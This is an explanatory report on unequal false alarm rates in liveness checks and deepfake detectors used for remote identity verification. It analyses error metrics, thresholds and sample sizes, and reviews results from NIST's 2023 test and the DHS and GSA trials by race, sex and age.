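# Unequal error rates in deepfake detectors and liveness checks

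## How liveness checks and deepfake detectors work and how their errors are counted

A liveness check is software that classifies what a camera captures as a living person or an imitation, such as a printed photo, a screen or a mask. Technical standards call this task presentation attack detection, or PAD. A deepfake detector is software that labels an image, a video or a voice recording as real or as made or altered by AI. Banks, employers and public agencies use liveness checks on people they deal with only online, and some also use deepfake detectors. Both tools sometimes label a real person as a fake, and researchers have found that this happens to some groups more often than others. The size of the measured gap depends a good deal on which step of the check the tester examined, which error they counted, which setting they used and how many people they tested.

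### One identity check, step by step

When someone opens a bank account on a phone, the app might first ask for a photo of an identity document, such as a driving licence. Software reads the text, compares it with the barcode or machine-readable strip, and checks the image for signs of forgery. This step can reject an honest applicant before the app has taken a picture of their face. *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, a 2025 paper by the French and German cybersecurity agencies (ANSSI and BSI), warns that poor lighting, poor focus and distortion impair text recognition. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the rulebook for online identity checks by US federal agencies, allows document software to reject up to one genuine document in ten.

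The applicant then takes a selfie, either a still or a short video, with whatever camera and light they have. The liveness check uses this selfie to assess only whether a living person was in front of the camera, not who that person is.

Face matching compares the selfie with the portrait on the licence and returns a similarity score. It fails in different ways from a liveness check, though people often confuse the two. A thief who holds up a good photo of the licence's owner may match the portrait, so only the liveness check can stop them. A thief who shows their own face should pass the liveness check but fail the match. Face matching also has two errors, the false match (two people taken for one) and the false non-match (one person taken for two), for which Temoshok and colleagues set ceilings of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 respectively. Researchers have studied demographic gaps in face matching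 for years but gaps in liveness checks much less, as Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues (2024) note in *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion*, a paper by Google staff. A well-documented gap in matching is not evidence for or against a gap in liveness checks.

Finally, the provider combines the results and accepts the applicant, asks for another try, passes the case to a human reviewer or refuses. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of honest users whom the whole process turns away, whichever step failed. Wrongful refusal may be the only error that matters to the applicant, since the app seldom explains which step went wrong.

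A deepfake detector can be used at several points in this sequence. Temoshok and colleagues require providers to analyse all digital media they receive during a remote check for signs of manipulation. This includes the picture of the licence, the selfie and, if a member of staff conducts the check by video call, the video feed. Detectors are also used outside identity checks, on a clip that a newsroom wants to verify or a voice on a phone line, with no document or second image to compare it with.

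### Attacks in front of the camera and behind it

In a presentation attack, the attacker puts something physical in front of the camera. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the examples of a silicone mask, a printed photo and a tablet display. The attacker may be trying to impersonate someone else to get into their account, or to evade recognition. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a digital image or video into the system in place of the camera's picture, often through a virtual camera, which is a program that the phone or computer treats as a real camera.

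A deepfake played on a tablet in front of the phone is a presentation attack, and the liveness check may detect the tablet's screen. If the deepfake is injected instead, there is no screen to detect. Some defences against injection examine the device rather than the face. They test for virtual cameras, emulators (software that imitates a phone) and phones whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions. Their false alarms would presumably depend more on people's devices than on their faces, which is a reason to report gaps in their error rates separately from those of liveness checks.

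Liveness checks can also be passive or active. A passive check only analyses the picture. An active check either requires the user to do something, such as blink or turn the head, or changes the lighting, for instance by flashing colours from the screen. The main argument for active checks is security. ANSSI and BSI (2023) recommend random challenges during the video because a digitally altered face is more likely to show glitches when the user has to respond. However, active checks disadvantage people who cannot do what the app requires, or cannot do it in time. Passive checks avoid this problem but rely entirely on a single image or clip.

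### Two errors and one threshold

Every test of these tools counts two fractions:

- false alarm rate = real people or real recordings labelled fake ÷ all real people or recordings in the test
- miss rate = attacks or fakes accepted as real ÷ all attacks or fakes in the test

The international standard for liveness checks calls the false alarm rate BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) and the miss rate APCER (attack presentation classification error rate). For deepfake detectors, researchers usually call the false alarm rate the false positive rate.

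Rejecting an honest user can be called a false negative or a false positive, depending on the system. For *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) worked with the US General Services Administration to test five commercial identity checks on 3,991 people. They call the rejection of an honest user a false negative, because the system failed to confirm a true identity. If a deepfake detector stopped the same person, the error would be a false positive, because the detector would have flagged a real person as fake.

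Both fractions depend on a threshold. The software gives each image a score, and in NIST's convention a higher score means a more likely attack. The operator picks a threshold $T$, and everything at or above it counts as an attack. With scores $b_1,\dots,b_N$ for the real images and $p_1,\dots,p_P$ for the attacks, Ngan and colleagues write

$$\text{BPCER}(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(b_i-T),\qquad \text{APCER}(T)=1-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}H(p_i-T),$$

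where $H$ is 1 if its argument is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The sums just count images above the line. One convention hides in them: when an algorithm cannot process an image at all, NIST gives it the highest possible score and so counts it as an attack. If a camera underexposes someone's face so badly that the software gives up, that person enters the statistics as a false alarm. A tester who dropped such images would report a lower rate, and possibly a smaller gap.

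An invented example shows the effect of the threshold. Suppose real users' scores in group A follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The curve for group B has the same shape but a mean of 0.5, because something about their faces, cameras or lighting looks slightly more like an attack to the software. Attack scores have mean 4 and standard deviation 1.

| Threshold | False alarms, group A | False alarms, group B | Misses | Gap in points | Ratio B to A |
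|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 4.7% | 12.1% | 1.0% | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| 1.88 | 3.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 2.38 | 0.9% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.1 | 3.5 |

(Gaps and ratios come from the unrounded rates.)

At a threshold of 1.88, the software wrongly flags 3% of group A and about 8.4% of group B, and misses about 1.7% of attacks. Raising the threshold to 2.38 lowers B's rate to 3% but raises misses to about 5.3%. No single threshold wrongly flags both groups at the same rate unless it flags everybody or nobody. The operator could in principle use 1.88 for A and 2.38 for B, but the app would first have to sort users into groups, and an attacker would gain by posing as a member of B. For face matching, Temoshok and colleagues require one fixed threshold for everyone. The alternative is to improve the software or the pictures until B's curve matches A's.

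Operators set the threshold according to which errors they most want to avoid. Ngan and colleagues contrast automated border gates, which handle large numbers of presumably honest travellers and need few false alarms, with access to bank accounts, where fraud is expensive and the operator will tolerate more of them. The top row of the table, where misses are held to 1%, corresponds to the bank's choice. It has the highest false alarm rates for both groups and the widest gap in percentage points. People are therefore most exposed to unequal false alarms where a refusal may block access to their money.

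How strongly a flag indicates fraud also depends on how common attacks are. If one session in a thousand is an attack, the software at a threshold of 1.88 flags roughly 30 honest users for every attack it catches when all the honest users belong to group A, and roughly 85 when they all belong to group B. A flag is therefore weak evidence of fraud, and weaker for a member of B.

The example simplifies by using one curve for all attacks. Attacks that imitate members of B might score lower than attacks that imitate members of A, which would make B's members easier to impersonate. Kleidermacher and colleagues consider this more serious than false alarms, because a miss can let someone else take over the account, while a false alarm usually means poor or denied service. That ranking is fair for unlocking a phone but less obvious for a benefit claim, where denied service may mean no income.

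### Differences, ratios and the impression they leave

The software is the same in every row of the table except for its threshold. As the threshold rises from 1.67 to 2.38, the difference between the groups' false alarm rates shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.1, but the ratio grows from 2.5 to 3.5. A vendor could truthfully announce that it had cut the gap by more than two thirds, and a critic could truthfully reply that members of B now face three and a half times the other group's risk of a false alarm, up from two and a half.

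This is a general property of such curves. The lawyer James Scanlan has argued the point about health and lending statistics since the 1980s, and his *Race and Mortality Revisited* (2014) gives a similar example. At one cutoff on a test, 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. Lowering the cutoff reduces these rates to 5% and about 13%. The difference drops from 17 points to 8, but the ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60. The ratio of pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09, closer to equality, so two people who both use ratios can disagree about whether the gap grew or shrank. Scanlan objects that US regulators pressed lenders and schools to make bad outcomes rarer in the belief that this would lower the ratio between groups, when it tends to raise it.

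He prefers to estimate the distance between the underlying curves, which in the invented example is half a standard deviation in every row. That figure separates the software's performance from the operator's choice of threshold. But it assumes the scores follow bell curves, which real scores may not, and it doesn't show how many people the software stops. The World Health Organization's *Chapter 22. Interpreting summary measures of health inequality* recommends reporting both the difference and the ratio. In its example, rates of 100% and 90% differ by ten points and have a ratio of 1.1, while rates of 20% and 10% also differ by ten points but have a ratio of 2. Printing the two rates and the threshold is better still, because readers can calculate the other measures from them.

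Ratios can also be calculated in several ways. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of face-matching results, lists the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's, and the worst divided by the average. In the middle row of the table above, worst over best is 2.8. Worst over the average for all users is about 1.5 if B makes up half of them, and 2.4 if B makes up a tenth. For face matching, the US federal guidelines limit this second ratio, so that no group may do more than 25% worse than the population as a whole. A large group can meet such a limit more easily because its own error rate has more effect on the overall figure.

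### Small groups

A test only estimates the true error rates, which the discussion so far has treated as known. If a group's true false alarm rate is 3%, a test with 576 members of the group will usually measure a rate between 1.6% and 4.4%. With 100 members, about one test in twenty will record no false alarms. In two groups of 100, the example's gap of 3% against 8.4% would show up as about 3 errors against 8, which a standard statistical test could not distinguish from chance. With 576 people in each group, the same gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Repeated photos of one person add less information than photos of new people, so a large number of images can make a test look more reliable than it is.

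Comparing many groups raises the chance of finding a gap that isn't real. Fatima and colleagues sorted their participants into thirteen categories of race, gender, age and skin tone. If each comparison carried a 5% risk of a false finding and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be close to half. To guard against this, they resampled the participants a thousand times, each time drawing a sample of the same size with repeats allowed, recomputing every group's refusal rate and recording the largest shift in any of them. They used the distribution of these largest shifts to set one margin for all the groups. For one product with an average refusal rate of 15.8%, the margin was 5.5 percentage points, so they called the product inequitable only if some group's rate fell outside 10.3% to 21.3%.

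That band is wide enough that a product can stay inside it either because its errors are even or because the test had too few people to show that they are uneven, and the word "equitable" does not distinguish the two cases. The 576 in the calculation above is the number of participants with the darkest skin tones in this study, and Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that a group of that size widens the margin for everyone. Dividing those 576 people by sex and three age bands leaves an average of 96 in each group, which gives a 15% refusal rate a margin of about seven points either way.

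### Race, skin tone, sex, age and disability

Testers can group people by race or by skin tone, but neither is a good substitute for the other. Race is a social category that participants usually report themselves, and people of one race vary widely in skin tone. Skin tone is closer to what a camera records. Many recent studies describe it on the Monk scale, a set of ten shades from light to dark devised by the skin tone researcher Ellis Monk. The scale is finer than a split into light and dark, but someone still has to pick each person's shade, and *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) treats that choice as subjective. Fatima and colleagues had participants choose their own shade, then merged the ten shades into three bands, 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 10. The last band's average would understate a high error rate confined to the darkest one or two shades.

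A more basic reason to keep the categories apart is that their error gaps may have different causes. NIST notes that poor lighting can underexpose dark skin and overexpose fair skin, and that a badly placed camera distorts the faces of very tall or short people. Sirotin (2021), in slides on 148 commercial face-matching systems, links the effect of face lightness to the camera's sensor, that of height to the camera's position and that of eyewear to hidden parts of the face. The slides also suggest, with a question mark, that trouble with older faces comes from the training data. These findings are about matching and may not all hold for liveness, but the same reasoning applies. Better lighting might close a gap by skin tone without reducing errors for older users, and a gap between men and women might come partly from height, hair or make-up.

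Disabled people are the hardest group to describe with an error rate. Some cannot see the outline on the screen, some cannot hold a phone still and others cannot blink on request, so no single rate describes them all. Neither the NIST test nor the study by Fatima and colleagues reports results by disability. Temoshok and colleagues require providers to examine face-matching errors by sex, age and skin tone. Their guidelines mention disabled people elsewhere, among those who may need a human helper to complete the process.

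### Stored images and live users

NIST ran its liveness test on images it already held, a design known in the standards as a technology evaluation. Every algorithm gets the same pictures, so the comparison is fair and anyone with the data can repeat it. Testing tens of thousands of images takes little more work than testing a few hundred. But as Ngan and colleagues say, this design leaves out live capture and any interaction with real users. The results therefore don't reflect people who misread an instruction, hold the phone too low or give up. The design also cannot test active checks, because a stored picture cannot respond to a challenge.

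In a scenario evaluation, people go through the process themselves. Fatima and colleagues had participants photograph their identity card and themselves with their own phones, in their own surroundings, once for each of the five products in random order. Such a test catches failures that tests on stored images miss, but the results included only people who finished all five checks. Those who dropped out may well have struggled most, so the true refusal rates could be higher. The results also count all refusals by the system together, whichever step caused them.

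A live test of the whole check can show a modest gap between groups even when one component has a large gap. Suppose the document step wrongly rejects 10% of honest users and face matching 1%, the ceilings in the federal guidelines, and the liveness check wrongly flags 3% of group A and 8.4% of group B, as before. If the errors are independent, the whole check refuses about 13.6% of A and 18.4% of B. The ratio between the groups' error rates is 2.8 for the liveness check but under 1.4 for the whole check. Testing one component on stored images, however, cannot show how many people the finished product will turn away.

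If each attempt by a member of group B had an independent 8.4% chance of failing, only 0.7% would fail twice in a row. But when the failure has a lasting cause, such as a face the software handles badly or a movement the user cannot make, the second attempt fails too. An error rate per image therefore doesn't show whether many people are briefly inconvenienced or a few are persistently shut out.

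## The NIST test of 82 liveness algorithms

In January and February 2023, NIST offered a free test to any developer of passive liveness software. Forty-five developers submitted one or two algorithms each, and Ngan and colleagues published the results for all 82 that September. Most of their report covers how well the software catches attacks, but a short section near the end compares false alarms by race and sex.

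### The images and the attacks

NIST ran the algorithms on 21,218 photos and 538 videos of real people and on about 20,000 images of attacks. A colour camera in a fixed position took all of them. The people in the pictures cooperated, kept a neutral expression and stayed near the middle of the frame. These conditions are closer to those of a passport photo than a selfie taken at home in poor light, so the camera and lighting problems that real applicants have were probably rare.

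The test included nine types of attack. Ngan and colleagues describe only the three that several developers' software detected well: printed or on-screen photos, silicone masks that cover the whole head, and ordinary protective face masks. They kept the other six secret, partly to stop developers from tuning their software to those attacks. They tested impersonation and evasion separately. All 82 algorithms tried to detect impersonation, and 27 had a second function for detecting evasion.

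The table gives results for impersonation from still photos. Each algorithm's threshold allows 1% false alarms in the two miss-rate columns and 1% misses in the last column.

| Attack | Attack images | Best miss rate | Tenth-best miss rate | Lowest false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed or on-screen photo | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.6% |
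| Silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% | 20% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 1.2% |

Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* judged that businesses could trust the best software to catch most attacks. That is fair for printed photos, but for type 4, a bank using the best algorithm would have had to reject a fifth of genuine photos to miss no more than 1% of attacks. Printed and on-screen photos were also harder to detect when the picture left out the edges of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands. Some of the software may have relied on those edges rather than on anything about the face.

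An algorithm's rank could depend on which error rate NIST held fixed. On type 1 attacks, the first of two algorithms from the British company iProov had the lowest false alarm rate when the threshold allowed 1% misses. When the threshold allowed 1% false alarms, it missed every attack, tying for last place with twelve others. This happened because it failed to process 1.6% of the genuine photos. NIST counts such failures as false alarms, so no useful threshold could bring its false alarm rate down to 1%.

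Using video and combining algorithms both improved accuracy. With misses held to 1%, the false alarm rate of an algorithm from Kasikorn Labs in Thailand fell from 19% on stills to 2% on videos from the same sessions. (NIST had only 79 videos of impersonation attacks, so one miss was enough to exceed the limit.) Adding up the scores of four strong algorithms cut the lowest false alarm rate on type 1 attacks from 6.9% to 0.4%. Ngan and colleagues did not break down either improvement by race or sex. If different products tend to fail on different groups, adding their scores should also narrow the gaps between groups, and would be a simple remedy to try.

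### False alarms by race and sex

For the demographic comparison, Ngan and colleagues used only the genuine still photos. For each algorithm, they found the threshold that wrongly flagged 3% of the photos of white men, or as close to 3% as the algorithm allowed, and applied it to five other groups. Three quarters of the photos show white people and 7% show Asian people. There were 9,265 photos of white women, 5,866 of white men, 2,464 of Black women, 1,119 of Black men, 735 of Asian women and 665 of Asian men.

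The false alarm rates varied from algorithm to algorithm, and Ngan and colleagues saw "no obvious trends" towards higher rates for any one group. This is evidence that liveness software does not generally flag Black women, for example, more often than white men, at least in good photographs. But the results for individual algorithms look different from those for all the algorithms taken together.

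The main text has bar charts for 12 selected algorithms per task, and an appendix has charts for 76 of the 82 algorithms on the impersonation task. The other six could not reach a 3% false alarm rate at any threshold. They include both algorithms from the British company Yoti and one from Trueface that failed to process 27% of the genuine photos. The highest mark on each chart's axis roughly shows the height of the tallest bar, but not which group it represents. On 27 of the 76 charts the highest mark is 3%, so no group did much worse than white men. On 29 it is 4% or 5%. On the remaining 20 it is 6% or more, so at least one group had about double the false alarm rate of white men or worse. Seven of those reach 10%, and the highest, for an algorithm from the Swiss company PXL Vision, reaches about 20%.

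Stronger algorithms had these gaps too. The next table lists the ten that missed the fewest printed and on-screen photos, using NIST's labels. The group rates are approximate, and the true rates may be a little higher.

| Algorithm | Misses at 1% false alarms | Highest false alarm rate in any group, with white men at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| idemia-011 | 0% | about 3% |
| idrnd-000 | 0% | about 4% |
| alice-001 | 0% | about 6% |
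| idrnd-001 | 0% | about 6% |
| kakao-001 | 0.1% | about 4% |
| hyperverge-002 | 0.1% | about 12% |
| iproov-001 | 0.3% | about 8% |
| meituan-001 | 0.4% | about 3% |
| stcon-000 | 0.8% | about 8% |
| hyperverge-001 | 0.8% | about 8% |

A buyer who compared only miss rates would see almost no difference between idemia-011 and hyperverge-002, but hyperverge-002 would produce about four times as many false alarms for one demographic group as for white men.

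Algorithms from the same company could also differ widely. Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan, submitted one whose worst group had a rate of about 4% and another whose worst group had about 15%. The figures for the Slovak company Innovatrics were about 8% and 3%. A single algorithm from Griaule reached about 4% when used to detect impersonation and about 15% when used to detect evasion. The genuine photos were the same both times, so the difference must come from the software. Such a gap is specific to one version of a product, and an update could remove or create it.

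### How much the finding can bear

Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. If each photo counts as an independent test and the true error rate is 3%, the measured rate for the 665 photos of Asian men has a margin of about 1.3 percentage points either way, compared with less than 0.4 points for the 9,265 photos of white women. A measured rate of 4% for Asian men would be within the 1.3-point margin, and 6% would be well outside it. Ngan and colleagues expect the uncertainty to be small even for the smallest groups because they processed so many images, but their tables count photos, not people. If, as an extreme case, each Asian man appeared in ten photos and the software treated all ten alike, the 665 photos would provide only as much information as 66 people, and the margin would grow to about four points. With 76 algorithms and five comparisons for each, a few rates of 8% could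 then occur by chance, but rates of 15% or 20% almost certainly could not.

The same reasoning limits the conclusion that there was no trend. Ngan and colleagues call their analysis "first-order", say that demographic effects were not a primary aim, and report no formal test for a shared pattern. Averaging over dozens of algorithms would help less than it might seem, because they all judged the same 665 photos of Asian men.

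Even a firm finding of no trend across products would not rule out large gaps between groups within every product. For example, each product might wrongly flag 3% of people in most groups but 9% in one group, with that group differing at random from one product to the next. Averaged over all products, every affected group would have a rate of about 4%, and no trend would appear. But a customer deals only with the product their bank has bought, and could still belong to the group it wrongly flags 9% of the time. The lack of a trend matters to a regulator asking whether the technology as a whole disadvantages one group, but a bank choosing a supplier needs the figures for that supplier's current version.

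The comparison also covers only one threshold per algorithm, set at a 3% false alarm rate. A bank that wants to catch type 4 attacks would need a stricter threshold, because the best algorithm had to flag 20% of genuine photos to catch them. At a stricter threshold, the gaps between groups would probably be wider in percentage points, as in the invented example earlier, and the order of the groups could change if their score distributions have different shapes.

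Ngan and colleagues did not report miss rates by group, so the test cannot show whether some people are easier to impersonate than others. For some attacks, they probably had too few images to do so. The 207 images of silicone masks, for example, would average about 35 for each of the six groups. A tester would also have to decide whether to assign each image to the group of the attacker or of the face on the mask. The researchers also did not analyse age or skin tone, and race is a poor substitute for skin tone.

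NIST left out active checks, which cannot be tested on stored images, as well as injection attacks and liveness systems that use special hardware, such as infrared light or depth sensors. Before the test, Biometric Update's *NIST plans new biometrics test for presentation attack detection systems* reported that the Department of Homeland Security would cover the hardware-based systems.

Vendors have nevertheless cited the test as proof of fairness. Aware (2023), a US company, announced that it had ranked as a top performer and that the test showed its algorithms to be accurate and "non-biased". The axes for its two algorithms stop at about 3% and 4%, which supports the narrower claim that no group had far more false alarms than white men at that threshold. Some groups may have had far fewer, which would also be a gap, and the test has no results on some errors, as the previous paragraphs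 explain. Aware's first place was for type 4 attacks, with the 20% false alarm rate shown in the first table above.

### NIST's separate record on face matching

NIST has studied demographic gaps in face matching for longer and in more detail. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) compared accuracy by sex, age and either race or country of birth. NIST had race labels only for police mugshots. For its other photos it used country of birth, limited to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace may be a reasonable stand-in for race. Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different groups, according to NIST's news release.

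In its running table, whose figures date from March 2025, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to allow three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It defines groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that the worst group's false positive rate is often more than 100 times the best group's, while absolute differences in performance are often below 1%. Such large ratios can accompany small absolute differences because false matches are so rare. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the gaps between groups persisted even as the ranking of the leading algorithms changed.

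According to NIST, false matches arise mainly because two people's faces are similar, and they occur even in pristine photos. A liveness check doesn't compare faces, so it cannot make this error, and the hundredfold ratios in these matching results are not evidence that liveness checks are biased, though people often cite them that way. The tests' names add to the confusion. Identity Week's *Two NIST studies evaluate face recognition software* covers the 2023 liveness test under a headline about face recognition.

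The other matching error, failing to recognise two photos of the same person, is more like a liveness false alarm. It depends strongly on photo quality, and a badly lit picture could plausibly cause both errors. This is a reason to test liveness checks on ordinary people's selfies, but it doesn't show how large the gap in error rates is, or that every product has one. NIST's liveness test used well-framed photos, so it could not answer either question.

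### What NIST has tested since

The liveness software in the 2023 report is now nearly four years old. Grother (2025), in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, slides by a co-author of that report, planned to restart the liveness test in the second half of 2025. Grother also promised new datasets, stressed the importance of the false alarm rate and announced a guideline for connecting laboratory tests with tests of deployed systems. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a second liveness report. *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a NIST web page updated in April 2025, lists tracks open to repeat submissions for face matching, morphed photos, image quality and age estimation, but not liveness. A vendor that has rewritten its software since early 2023 therefore seems to have no newer NIST result to show buyers. The Department of Homeland Security,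 by contrast, now runs recurring tests of both liveness and deepfake detection, as Singal (2026) reported in October in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*.

NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing test of software that detects morphs, is the closest its face programme comes to testing deepfake detectors. A morph is a blend of two people's photos, made so that both can pass as the holder of one passport. NIST sets each detector's threshold to flag 0.3% of genuine photos overall, then lists the share of morphs it misses in each of several collections. The results page, with figures last updated in January 2026, has no breakdown by race, sex or age. A low overall rate does not rule out a gap between groups. If a detector flagged 2.1% of genuine photos from a group that made up a tenth of the sample and 0.1% of everyone else's, the overall rate would still be 0.3%, although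 the first group's rate would be 21 times the other.

NIST does not seem to have published error rates by demographic group for any detector of synthetic media. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described a platform that will grade AI models in selected areas on data that NIST supplies. NIST could use it to run the same kind of comparison on deepfake detectors that it ran on liveness software in 2023, provided that it labels the people in its recordings by demographic group and includes enough people from each group.

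## US government trials with live volunteers

NIST used stored photos, so it could not measure how well liveness checks work for people who have to hold the phone and follow instructions. Two other US agencies have run trials with live volunteers. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paid people to use liveness checks in a laboratory. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's Login.gov sign-in service, had people go through whole identity checks on their own phones. DHS found that older people had much more trouble with active checks. GSA found that one product rejected Black users more often than other users, but the study's design leaves it unclear whether the liveness step contributed.

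### The 2024 demonstration and its age gap

DHS held its first trial, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), at the Maryland Test Facility, with separate parts for identity documents, face matching and liveness. For the liveness part, DHS chose six of the eight active systems and 15 of the 17 passive systems that applied, and considered the selection broadly representative of the state of the art. About 660 volunteers took part, and the testers staged more than 1,200 attacks. DHS kept the products anonymous and presented the results in a webinar, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*.

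The target false alarm rate was 1%, and anything under 3% passed. Like NIST, DHS counted a failure to give an answer as a false alarm. The table combines figures from that article and from Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

| | Active systems | Passive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 6 | 15 |
| Honest users accepted by the worst system | 41% | 62% |
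| Honest users accepted by the median system | 85% | 100% |
| Systems that met the false alarm pass mark | 0 | 9 |
| Systems that stopped every attack | 2 | 2 |

The active systems wrongly rejected 9% of volunteers aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. DHS tested each active system on an iPhone and an Android phone, and 10 of the 12 combinations wrongly rejected older users at a significantly higher rate. In NIST's test, the gaps by race and sex varied by algorithm. The age gap appeared in nearly all the active checks, which suggests that it comes from something the products share, such as asking the user to perform a task. A bank therefore could not count on avoiding it by changing supplier.

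The 20% may include older volunteers whose faces the software misread, as well as others who misunderstood an instruction or ran out of time. The slowest active system took nearly 40 seconds on average, and DHS wanted less than 30. The 20% is also an average for everyone aged 46 and over, including people in their eighties. If errors keep rising with age, the rate for the oldest users is well above 20%.

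Biometric Update reported no consistent gaps in the active systems by gender, race or skin tone. For each demographic characteristic, one or two of the 15 passive systems had a significant gap, which is close to what chance would produce. If none of the 15 had a real gap and each comparison had a 5% risk of a false finding, at least one system would show a gap a little more than half the time. DHS may have corrected for this, in which case the findings deserve more weight.

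The median passive system made no errors, so at least half of the passive systems had no measured gap between any groups. With about 660 volunteers, a system with a perfect score could still have an actual false alarm rate of up to about 0.5%, or 3% within a group of 100. It could therefore wrongly flag one group several times as often as another, but at these settings few people in either group would be affected.

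Error rates also differed significantly between phones, both for honest users and for attacks, and active checks generally ran faster on iPhones.

The French company Idemia said it had achieved the highest accuracy and fairness in the trial because it had caught every attack in each gender, race and skin tone group. That is a good result, but it doesn't cover age, where the active systems had their clearest gap, or errors on honest users. None of the six active systems, including Idemia's, met the pass mark for false alarms.

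### Passive checks in dim light and without a helper

DHS tested active and passive checks differently, so the apparent advantage of passive checks for older users in the table may partly reflect the test conditions. Volunteers used the active systems live, while the passive systems analysed selfies taken earlier, in good light and under staff supervision. A helper who straightens the phone prevents some of the errors an older user might make alone.

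The laboratory team that tests for DHS measured how much this help matters in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026). In September 2024, the team photographed 634 volunteers with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. They ran the photos through nine commercial passive systems, whose developers had aimed for 1% false alarms. In the first condition, staff guided the volunteer in office lighting (600 to 650 lux) and checked the picture. The second was the same but almost dark (20 lux or less). In the third, the light was good but the volunteer followed on-screen instructions, and an app took the photo once the face was centred and the right size.

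The table gives each system's false alarm rate on whichever phone was worst for it.

| System | Office light, staff help | Good light, no help | Low light, staff help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Seven of the nine systems stayed under 3% on all three phones in the first condition, which resembles the one DHS had used. Four did so without a helper, and only system G did so in low light. Howard and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate that a typical system's false alarm rate would rise from 1.4% in the office condition to 2.8% without help and 5.4% in low light.

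Differences between phones were almost as large as differences between vendors. In low light, system C wrongly flagged 66% of people on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. No phone was best for every system. Without a helper, system D had its lowest rate on the iPhone, at 5%, and its highest on the Samsung, at 21%. All three phones were expensive models from 2022, so the results are weak evidence of how the systems perform on cheap or old phones.

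These effects can produce a gap between groups even if the software treats all faces alike. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another apply in a dim room with an iPhone, and everyone else applies in good light. System C would wrongly flag about 20% of the first group and 7% of the second. The typical system in the model would flag 2.6% and 1.8%. A bank that looked only at its refusal figures might conclude that the software was biased against the first group's faces and retrain it on more of those faces without fixing the problem.

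Low light could also cause more errors for people with dark skin than for people with fair skin. The team had the data to test this because it recorded each volunteer's age, race and sex and measured skin lightness at the temples with an instrument, which is more objective than asking people to choose a shade. But Howard and colleagues published no false alarm rates by group, in low light or otherwise.

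### The 2025 rally and its pass marks

DHS repeated the exercise in 2025 as the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), and the liveness results came out in March 2026. The rally's stated aims included answering questions about the "performance, risks, and fairness" of the technology, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*. This time 645 volunteers tested six active and 12 passive systems on the same three phones Howard and colleagues had used.

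DHS set a minimum pass mark and a stricter goal for each of several measures. The pass mark for false alarms was 5%, looser than the previous year's 3%. The figures below come from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

| | Active systems (6) | Passive systems (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the pass mark for false alarms | 2 | 8 |
| Met the pass mark for misses | 3 | 1 |
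| Met every pass mark | 1 | 1 |

One active system, from Idemia, and one passive system, from the US company Paravision, met every pass mark. Idemia's system wrongly flagged 4.8% of honest users, which would have failed under the earlier limit. It missed 3.3% of attacks and took 23 seconds. Paravision's wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of honest users, missed 1.7% of attacks and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Identy.io stopped every attack but narrowly failed because it wrongly flagged about 6% of honest users. It had the highest user satisfaction of the active systems, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

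Eight passive systems met the standard for false alarms, but seven of them let through too many attacks. A stricter threshold might fix that, but it would probably widen the gaps between groups. It is therefore less reassuring that a passive system treats honest users evenly if it also misses a large share of attacks. Paravision's result shows that a passive check can do well on both kinds of error, at least in this laboratory.

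The public accounts of RIVR contain less detail about older users than those of the first trial. Paravision (2026) stated that DHS had reported greater variability across populations in some active systems, including higher error rates among older users. It also stated that its own product was stable across age groups, but gave no figures for either claim. Paravision competes with the makers of active systems and benefits from drawing attention to the problem, but its account agrees with the earlier trial, in which 10 of 12 combinations had the same gap. The age gap probably persisted in at least some products, though it may have been smaller.

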